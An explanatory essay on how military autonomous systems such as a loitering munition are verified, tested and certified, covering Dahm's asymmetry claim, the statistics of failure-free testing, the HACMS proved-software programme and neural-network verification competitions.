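# Verification and certification of military autonomous systems and the balance of capability between states

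## What are verification and certification, and why might they affect the balance between states?

Before an armed force fields a new system, it gathers evidence that the system will do its job without doing anything it must not. Verification is the part of this work that shows the system meets its specification. Certification follows, when a responsible authority formally accepts that the evidence is sufficient for a stated use. Both become much harder when a system chooses its own actions. In May 2010 Werner Dahm, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that this difficulty could give an advantage to states that do not insist on certification.

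Dahm made the argument in the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a nine-month study of the technologies the service should pursue over the next two decades. The conclusions were his own, not official policy. He thought the biggest opportunity the study had found was far wider use of autonomy, which would save manpower and let a force act faster than opponents who plan at human speed. He wrote that methods already existed for much more autonomy than the Air Force was using, but that the service lacked a way to verify and validate the resulting systems. A highly adaptive system can meet far more situations than anyone could test, so only relatively low levels of autonomy could be certified. An adversary that didn't require certification might field systems with higher levels. Because autonomous systems are easy to build compared with the methods for certifying them, Dahm saw "an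 inherent asymmetry that favors adversaries", referred to below as the asymmetry claim.

In his covering letter he estimated that the missing methods might take a decade or more. Elsewhere in the study he thought it reasonable to expect them within the decade if research put more weight on them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he called the problem his highest priority for any extra research money. Sixteen years have passed, and the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs such weapons, still assigns an under secretary to oversee research priorities for new methods.

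### What the claim assumes

For the claim to hold, and for Dahm's remedy to work, four things have to be true:

1. Certification delays the fielding of highly autonomous systems, or rules some of them out.
2. Rival states do not carry the same burden.
3. Systems without certification work well enough to matter.
4. Better methods of verification and validation would remove the gap.

Dahm claimed that certification limits which autonomous systems a state can field. A state that requires certification would go without the whole class of systems beyond that limit for as long as the methods to certify them were missing, rather than fielding them after a fixed delay of, say, two years.

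Dahm wrote only that rivals "may be willing" to do without certification. A rival that did so could still test its weapons. Its commanders presumably want weapons that hit the enemy, and it can run trials for years without any authority having to sign a certificate. It would be certain to avoid only the formal requirement. How much time and money that saves depends on how much evidence it would have gathered anyway.

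Dahm's own reasoning gives a reason to doubt the assumption that uncertified systems work. He explained that without suitable methods, developers cannot detect the errors in highly autonomous systems. A rival's engineers lack those methods too, and would miss the same kinds of error. The rival gains an advantage only if the errors turn out to be rare, or if it is more willing to tolerate them than the certifying state is. For instance, it might accept a weapon that occasionally attacks the wrong vehicle.

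Better methods would close only the part of the gap that comes from missing evidence. Dahm expected US forces to keep humans in control of strike decisions for the foreseeable future, under legally reviewed rules of engagement, and he thought adversaries were unlikely to accept such limits. These limits are a second source of asymmetry, and a state that keeps a person in the decision as a matter of policy will continue to do so however good its evidence about the machine becomes. Even a method that works leaves the certifying state three years behind if it takes three years to apply.

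The worry about adversaries has since entered American doctrine. According to the Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 warns that adversaries' progress in AI and the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Dahm, who had earlier raised the same worry, instead wanted the Air Force to lead the research on verification and validation.

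### One weapon, from specification to certificate

An example helps distinguish verification from certification. Suppose an army orders a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. This one is designed to attack vehicles that carry air-defence radars. A receiver picks up radar signals, a camera captures images of their source, and software determines whether the source is a radar vehicle. The specification requires the munition to stay inside a box thirty kilometres on a side, search for at most two hours, attack only three listed types of vehicle, and come down on empty ground if it finds none.

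*Verification* checks those requirements one at a time. To show that the munition stays in its box, engineers can analyse the navigation software and simulate flights in which someone jams the satellite signal. They might use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the software has a stated property for every input in a stated set. They might also add run-time assurance, a simple and trusted monitor that takes over before the main software can fly the munition out of the box. Vehicle recognition is less straightforward to verify, because "attack only the listed types" has to become a number before anyone can check it, such as the share of other vehicles in an agreed set of images that the software may mistake for a target.

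*Validation* is checking whether the specification, and the munition built to it, suit the real task and setting. The agreed images may show clean vehicles in open desert, while the enemy parks his under nets between houses. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the 2023 directive, described a radar-homing missile in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. After launch, the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it without human control, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. Such a missile could meet its specification in full. The fault would be that the specification never mentioned schools, and further checking against it would not reveal the omission. Dahm, like most of the field, writes "V&V" for verification and validation together. The distinction matters here because engineers can respond to a failed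 verification by fixing the machine, whereas a failed validation means they have to reconsider what they wanted it to do.

*Test and evaluation* supplies much of the evidence for both. The army runs the munition in simulation, flies it over a range where real radar vehicles stand among lorries and decoys, and takes it on exercises with the soldiers who will launch it. People then have to judge the results, because forty successful flights over a familiar range may be poor evidence of how the munition will perform in a valley where it has never flown.

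*Certification* is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that all this is enough. The developers may set out their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that the munition is acceptable for a stated use. The authority accepts the munition only for certain operating conditions, meaning the environments, targets and tasks named in the certificate. For example, a certificate might cover use against three named vehicle types in open desert, in an area with no known civilian radars. It would not cover using the same munition over a city.

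The authority also has to decide how much doubt to accept. Given the same evidence about this munition, one state could certify it and another could refuse. A state that feared falling behind could therefore require less evidence, which would be easier than doing the research Dahm called for.

In a *legal weapons review*, a state determines whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to do this for any new weapon. For the same munition, the lawyers would ask whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. To answer, they need the engineers' figures on what it misidentifies as a radar vehicle. A lawful weapon may still be too unreliable to certify, and a weapon that works perfectly may be unlawful. Dahm thought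 better methods would bring both trust in such systems and the "legal freedom to field" them.

### How autonomous is the munition?

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition still applies when an operator is watching and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who tells a munition to find any vehicle of three types inside a box has not selected a target, so the munition is autonomous. Small changes in how soldiers use the munition would change its classification.

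| Version of the munition | What the operator does | What the munition does alone | Class under the US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by hand | Steers it onto the vehicle by video | Keeps itself level | None: the directive leaves out manually guided munitions |
| Lock-on | Picks one vehicle on a screen | Follows the vehicle and dives | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised search | Sets the box and vehicle types, watches, can stop the attack | Searches, picks a vehicle, attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous |
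| Unsupervised search | Sets the box and vehicle types, then launches | Searches, picks a vehicle, attacks | Autonomous |

Specialists disagree about close relatives of this weapon. Horowitz calls the radar-homing, or anti-radiation, missile semi-autonomous because the pilot fires at a radar he believes is a legitimate target. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count such missiles as autonomous under the Pentagon's own definition. They can both be right because the same missile can be used in different ways. A missile fired at one known radar fits the semi-autonomous class, but if the pilot fires it into a valley to find whatever radar is there, nobody has selected the target. The class therefore depends on what the operator knew and intended, which inspecting the missile alone would not reveal.

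Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a matter of degree and recommend stating it separately for each step of an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine, as one where a human selects the target and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack. Its autonomy therefore covers tracking and the strike but not the choice of target. Each step that passes from a person to the machine adds a requirement that engineers must write down and then find evidence for. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argues that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, and that asking whether it is autonomous is of little use.

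By Horowitz's count, about forty militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Many of these are ship guns such as the Phalanx, which follows fixed rules and can shoot down incoming missiles by itself once an operator switches it to that mode. Such weapons are autonomous under the directive but sit low on Dahm's scale. Dahm was concerned with systems that plan their own missions and adapt as their surroundings change, including cyber defence and air operations centres as well as aircraft. Many of these systems would never fire a shot. He also assumed that American forces would leave the choice of targets to people, so applying his asymmetry claim to weapons that choose their own targets takes it further than he did.

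It can also be unclear which components count as part of the weapon. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed by consensus to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required functional integration. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording could cover much more. If a munition relies on a distant sensor and an analysis program, both might count as components, and the combination could change from one attack to the next. Sari suggests that Article 36 might then require review of equipment that is not itself a weapon. Engineers would similarly have to verify a system whose parts nobody can list in advance.

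### Parts that learn

The munition's camera software is probably a learned component. Developers trained a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, using thousands of labelled pictures to adjust the numbers until its answers were mostly right. Engineers usually verify software by comparing what the code does with its specification, line by line if necessary. No line of this code defines what a radar vehicle looks like, so the evidence consists largely of how the network performs on pictures that were not used in training.

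Whether a weapon stops learning before launch matters a great deal for testing. A network that its developers freeze at the factory may be hard to understand, but the army can test the same system it will use in war. It cannot do this if the munition keeps learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood conclude that weapons which learn in real time almost certainly cannot go through the necessary testing, and that using them would therefore probably be unlawful. They go too far when they say the same of any weapon that can change its own internal states, since a timer does that, as does the tracking software in an ordinary guided missile. Their argument is a good one against weapons that rewrite their own rules in combat, and the part about testing also applies to a rival's weapons, because a state that dispenses with certification still will not know what such a munition is going to attack.

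### Treaty verification

Verification also has a different meaning in arms control, where it is the process of checking that another state keeps an agreement. Suppose two states agreed that a person must choose every vehicle their loitering munitions attack. Each state's engineers could verify that their own munition waits for that choice, because they have the code and the design documents and can run as many trials as the budget allows. An inspector from the other state would see only what the owner chose to show. A munition that locks on to a vehicle chosen by a person and one that searches for targets alone can share an airframe, a seeker and a warhead, and differ only in software that the owner could replace soon after the inspector leaves. So a state might have excellent evidence about its own munition and still be unable to convince a rival, unless it showed the rival the code and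 found a way to prove that every munition it owns runs the same code.

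## Why can testing alone not certify a highly autonomous system?

Before a state can convince a rival of anything about its munition, it has to know what the munition will do. It can run the munition many times and count the failures, which works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. Nobody can test every situation, and even a large sample gives little information about an event that occurs once in a million flights. War makes this harder still, because the enemy influences which situations arise.

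### Counting the cases

Suppose twenty conditions affect the loitering munition, such as wind, haze, the angle of the sun, the type of vehicle, the netting over it and the strength of the jamming. If each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations. A simulator that ran a million cases a second would need 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years, to try each combination once.

Those are round numbers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may meet at "billions to trillions of combinations". The same simulator could run a trillion in under twelve days, although no army could fly that many sorties. But this count treats each sortie as one fixed situation, and a two-hour search is a sequence of situations. If a single condition can take any of its ten values in each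 ten-minute interval, that condition alone has 10¹² possible histories over the two hours.

Engineers can normally leave most cases untested because they have a physical model of how the system behaves between the ones they test. If a wing holds at loads of two and four tonnes, they can be confident it will hold at three. They often have no such model of a neural network. The Department of Defense warns that small, deliberate changes to the input can deceive a learned component, and correct answers at noon and at two o'clock do not guarantee a correct answer at one. Like Dahm, the European Defence Agency considers testing every scenario unfeasible once autonomy rises.

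### What a clean record proves

An army that cannot try everything can take a sample. Let *p* be the chance that the munition fails on any one sortie, and suppose that one sortie's result has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* sorties without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck, so the record counts as evidence that *p* is small. To find how small, set the chance of a clean record at 5 per cent:

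(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. An army that wants to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 sorties needs about 3,000 sorties with no failure.

If the munition fails once during the trials, the army has to add the chance of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side, which raises the 3 to roughly 4.74.

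| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 sorties | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

An army that stops at 3,000 sorties with one failure can claim only that the munition fails less than about once in 630. Flying the other 1,740 sorties only after seeing the failure would make the test too lenient. Under that rule, a munition whose true failure rate is one in 1,000 would have almost an 8 per cent chance of passing, when the army had meant to allow 5 per cent. These figures also assume that nobody repairs the fault, because after a repair the earlier flights are evidence about different software.

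A test that permits no failures can also reject good weapons. A munition that fails once in 2,000 sorties is twice as reliable as the army requires, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 sorties without a failure. To avoid rejecting weapons like this, the army would have to allow some failures and fly many more sorties.

Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They worked at NASA and had aircraft and reactor controls in mind. Designers of these systems often aim for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a mission of up to ten hours. For a ten-hour mission, that means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers running 10,000 copies day and night would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

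Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Reported crashes of all kinds are far more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles of driving can provide useful evidence about them.

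The amount of testing a munition needs also depends on the consequences of failure. If a failure means crashing in empty desert, an army might accept a rate of one in 100, and the 300 failure-free sorties needed to support that rate are feasible. It would presumably want a far lower rate of mistaken attacks on buses, and the number of sorties needed to demonstrate that soon becomes impractical. A rival that skips certification would need just as many sorties to establish the same failure rate.

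### Ways to need fewer trials

Programmers can predict a program's failure rate by extrapolating from how it fell after earlier repairs, but finding the remaining bugs may still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Their curve reached the rate they needed after 23 repairs, but failures would by then be so rare that finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years.

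Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that the failures may well not be independent. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a very reliable system, engineers could not even detect the problem, because a century of testing would probably not reveal that two versions failed together once in ten million hours. Three neural networks trained on the same pictures might well share blind spots too.

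A better objection to the calculations is that they assume total ignorance at the start. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, points out that nobody develops a vehicle without taking precautions first. The contributor prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Suppose the munition is either good, failing once in 10,000 sorties, or bad, failing once in 500. If the engineers initially saw a 10 per cent chance that it was bad, 1,000 sorties without a failure would reduce that to under 2 per cent. If they began at 50 per cent, the same sorties would reduce it to 13 per cent. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, since the result depends heavily on the initial estimate, which did not come from testing.

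Measurement still has some value. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Such levels may be enough for a munition's navigation, or for a weapon that flies only where there are no civilians.

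### How war breaks the formula

These calculations apply only if sorties in war face the same mix of conditions as sorties in the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls this best case "invariance of everything".

A system's measured failure rate can depend heavily on the mix of situations in which it is tested. One example is ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) includes the system's results on several sets of simulated encounters, measured by the rate of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With the same version of the software, these occurred in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters in one set and 187 of every 10,000 in another, a roughly hundredfold difference caused only by the change in encounters.

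In war, the enemy deliberately changes the conditions a weapon faces. Suppose the munition overlooks a radar vehicle only when a certain pattern of netting covers it, and that pattern appears in one test sortie in 10,000. An enemy who discovers the pattern can hang it over all his radar vehicles, and the munition will then fail almost every time. The failure rate measured in testing was correct, but only as an average over the test conditions, which the enemy has since replaced.

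The army also has little data from which to build a realistic mix. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of how engineers design and validate such systems, reports that the models behind ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The pilots in those tracks were not trying to mislead anyone. The Department of Defense says that data on how adversaries will behave in future conflicts are unavailable, and that adversary nations conceal what they have and mislead American observers about their plans and tactics.

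Simulation can supply many trials, but they only show how a munition performs in the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out something that brings the munition down once in 500 real sorties, a billion clean simulated sorties will not reveal it. Engineers therefore have to check the simulator against real flights, which are few. ACAS X only advises pilots and was tested in peacetime, yet its team flew 279 scripted encounters during development and used them partly to correct its simulation tools. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that when airline pilots later flew with the system for nine months, their experience led to further changes in its alerts and tracking.

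Test sorties may also be less independent than they look. An army that flies 3,000 sorties over ten landscapes learns a lot about those ten, but it has sampled only ten of all the landscapes in which it might fight. Even if the system succeeds in all ten, that result is compatible with failure in as many as a quarter of the rest. Every munition also runs the same software, so if one has a fault that appears in a particular valley, they all have it.

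Several systems together can fail in ways that none of them shows alone. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses messages between pairs of aircraft to coordinate which should climb and which should descend. In some simulated encounters among three aircraft, each received conflicting messages from the other two. The software then gave all three the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the fault, but no test with two aircraft could have exposed it. A group of twenty munitions has many more combinations that could interact, including 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

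Testers may not agree on what counts as a failure for some autonomous systems. A missed vehicle is clearly a failure, but for a system that plans a whole mission, the Department of Defense notes that complex scenarios may have no established correct solution to compare with the plan.

### Choosing the tests better

Testers can do much better than sampling at random. *Combinatorial testing* assumes that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide, so trying every combination of a few values at least once may be enough. With twenty conditions of ten values each, there are 19,000 possible pairs of values, and a single case includes 190 of them. A random case has a 1 per cent chance of including any given pair. After 1,000 random cases, the expected number of missing pairs is below one, so some set of 1,000 cases must include them all. By the same reasoning, 25 million cases can include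 every combination of six values. The simulator that would take three million years to run every possible case could run those in 25 seconds.

This greatly reduces the number of tests needed, provided that failures depend on few conditions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, near-collisions rarely had a single cause. In one, the aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first alert. One of the aircraft had already made two vertical manoeuvres. Tests that covered every pair of conditions could easily have missed this combination. The timing also mattered, and a list of fixed values does not include timing.

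*Failure search* is a method of looking directly for situations in which a system fails. For *Adaptive Stress Testing*, researchers let a learning algorithm control the random events in a simulator, such as the pilots' manoeuvres before an alert. The algorithm gained points for causing near-collisions and scored higher when the events it chose were more likely. When the aircraft did not nearly collide, it lost points according to how far apart they stayed. On a prototype of ACAS X, it found near-collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. These figures are not failure rates, because the researchers chose starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble, and many of the failures required very unusual flying.

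The method is also useful for comparing two systems. The researchers ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was to replace, and searched 2,700 starting situations for sequences of events in which only one of them failed. They found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. An army could compare a new munition with an old one in the same way. But when the search finds no failures, nobody knows whether none exist or the algorithm missed them. A search like this also needs a representative simulator, and the army doesn't have one for an enemy's future behaviour.

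*Importance sampling* lets testers estimate the failure rate from far fewer trials. They run dangerous cases more often than would happen in real use, then correct the result for the difference. Suppose decoys appear in one sortie in 1,000, and the munition attacks the wrong target in a tenth of those. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so random sampling would take a million runs to produce about 100 failures. If every run includes decoys, 1,000 runs produce about as many, and the tester divides the resulting rate by 1,000. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* recommends the technique for collision avoidance, where a one-in-a-billion event would otherwise take billions of simulated encounters, but warns that deciding which cases to favour can be difficult.

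The correction is only as accurate as the estimate that the munition will meet a decoy on one sortie in 1,000. Radar records provide such figures for airline traffic, but in a war the enemy decides how many decoys to put out. If he puts them in half the places the munition searches, it will attack the wrong target once in 20 sorties, 500 times as often as originally estimated. The finding that decoys fool the munition a tenth of the time would still hold, but only for the kinds of decoy that the testers thought of.

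## How much can mathematical proof guarantee?

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, however often each one occurs. An enemy who deploys more decoys can therefore make an estimate of a munition's failure rate wrong without invalidating a proof. It is hard to state the right property, finish the proof, and make the set wide enough to include what the munition will encounter. Engineers have come closest to doing all three with conventional code.

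### Proved code on a helicopter

*HACMS*, a case study from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme. The programme's researchers wrote software along with proofs that a computer could check, and a red team of professional hackers then attacked it. The researchers began with a hobbyist's quadcopter whose software was not partitioned, so an attacker who broke into any part could reach the rest. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines and divided the code into partitions. After that, the red team failed to get in.

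The next aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a crew. The red team quickly broke in and took over the flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune to cyber-attack. According to Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program*, researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers, who alone had access to the helicopter, then applied them to it. *SMACCM*, a project timeline from Trustworthy Systems, records a successful flight in July 2015 with the mission computer running on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates programs from one another.

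The red team had six weeks to attack the new version and failed. DARPA then made the attack easier by letting the hackers start inside the partition that ran the camera. They could not get out of that partition or disrupt anything else, even when they tried again during a flight with two pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter performed. By contrast, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, hackers in a demonstration for the hacker conference DEF CON got into a conventional quadcopter through its camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its control link and flew it back to their own base.

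A better team might have found a flaw that this one missed in six weeks of failed attacks. But the proof shows that, as long as the hardware behaves as assumed, no program in the camera's partition can reach the flight controls except through channels the designers allowed. The researchers also verified the parsers, the routines that turn incoming messages into data, because faulty parsers are behind a significant share of successful attacks. DARPA (2025) still described the system as never having been hacked. These results count against the asymmetry claim for this kind of software, since a rival that skipped verification could lose its drones to the other side's hackers.

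The proofs do not establish that a command is sensible. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider harmless-looking commands that lead to a failure. If someone with a valid password sends a correctly formatted order to fly into a hill, software with no such faults may carry it out. These methods could stop an attacker in the loitering munition's camera software from reaching the fuse, but they would not show that the software can recognise a radar vehicle, because that would require proving something about a neural network.

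### Bounding a network's answers

Since reading a neural network's code line by line reveals little, engineers state a property of the whole network *N*. They choose a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and try to show that

for every *x* in *X*, *N*(*x*) is in *Y*.

A verifier is a program that searches for an exception to a stated requirement. If it finds one, engineers can run that counterexample themselves. If it shows that no exception exists, they have a proof. It may also run out of time without settling the question.

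Most of the calculation is easy to handle because each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, which a verifier can write as a linear equation. Many networks then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). This step is harder to handle because it gives each neuron two cases, so *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as what limits the straightforward approach.

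A network with two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose it helps to keep the munition in its box. The input *x* is the munition's position across the box, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and the output *y* is how sharply it turns back towards the middle:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5, the sharpest turn the airframe can withstand. The simplest method is to work out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does −*x*. Each neuron's output then lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at once, but the method doesn't account for this because it treats the two neurons as unrelated.

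Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 restores the connection:

| Range of *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (no split) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The output is at most 1 in both halves, so the property holds. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.8, the verifier could have returned *x* = 0.9 as a counterexample.

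A better bound can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) never rises above the straight line (1 + *x*)/2, nor max(0, −*x*) above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1. The best current verifiers combine straight-line bounds like these with splitting. In a large network the bounds usually loosen from layer to layer, so the verifier has to split more often.

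### From collision avoidance to photographs

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined larger networks, which were prototypes for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers were exploring whether 45 networks, together under three megabytes, could replace a table of advice that took up more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn or no turn.

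Each network has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU has two possible cases, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex delays splitting a neuron into its two cases for as long as it can, and splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. The researchers used it to prove for 42 networks that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the verifier timed out on four more.

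Thirty-five networks failed one requirement, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that the failure turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That may be right, but a certifying authority should be wary of developers who drop a requirement after their system has failed it.

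Researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them. Its results on other tasks were more mixed:

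| Task in 2026 | Parameters per network | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
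| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. It solved 2,575 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The main track grew from 16 groups of questions to 24 between the two competitions, so the higher total mostly reflects a bigger competition.

The 94 per cent figure makes verification look easier than it is. It includes 1,182 counterexamples, which are useful to engineers but show that the network lacks the property being checked. Nearly a third of the questions concern sentence-classification networks with only about 4,000 parameters. A minimal tool built as a baseline solved 46 per cent of the questions.

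The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN resolved every question about the network with 138 million parameters, although some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It left 77 of 200 unresolved for transformers less than a thousandth of that size, whose calculations are more complicated than a series of ReLUs. The road-sign results are a reason for caution about relying on test scores. Two of the three networks classified more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any property of the three networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to most of the properties.

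Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness scale in every pixel, classified 84 per cent of test pictures correctly. The verifier could prove that the correct answer would survive such changes for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. An army that insisted on the stronger guarantee would get a munition that misclassifies ordinary pictures more often.

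Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and the tool in fourth place had 94. A false proof can also escape notice, because the rules count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. The people who set these questions had already removed any with easily found counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, so its 200 proofs deserve some suspicion. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which HACMS already had for its code.

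A proof also may not hold on the machine that runs the system, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computer chips round numbers. In 2025 the organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could work on one machine and fail on another. An army would therefore want the proof to cover the arithmetic of the chip in its munition.

### What should the engineers prove?

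The specification for ACAS Xu is fairly easy to write because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and "directly ahead" is a range of angles. The munition's camera produces brightness values, and nobody has an accepted formula for which combinations of them show a radar vehicle. If the engineers had one, they could have programmed it instead of training a network.

The claim "this vehicle is a lawful target" is even harder to guarantee. Suppose the crew of one radar vehicle is tracking aircraft, while the crew of an identical vehicle has just surrendered by radio. The camera could record the same image of both, yet attacking the second crew would be unlawful. A network whose only input is the image must give the same output for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. More computing power won't help, because the image doesn't show whether the crew has surrendered.

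For images, researchers usually prove only that a network will keep giving a particular picture its correct label if every pixel is allowed to change slightly. This rules out some attacks that depend on tiny changes to the image, but a net over the vehicle or a view from the other side changes the pixels far more. One task in VNN-COMP allows the camera to move, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. The movements are on the scale of 0.00025 of a degree or a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a munition flying at 50 metres a second covers in a fifth of a microsecond.

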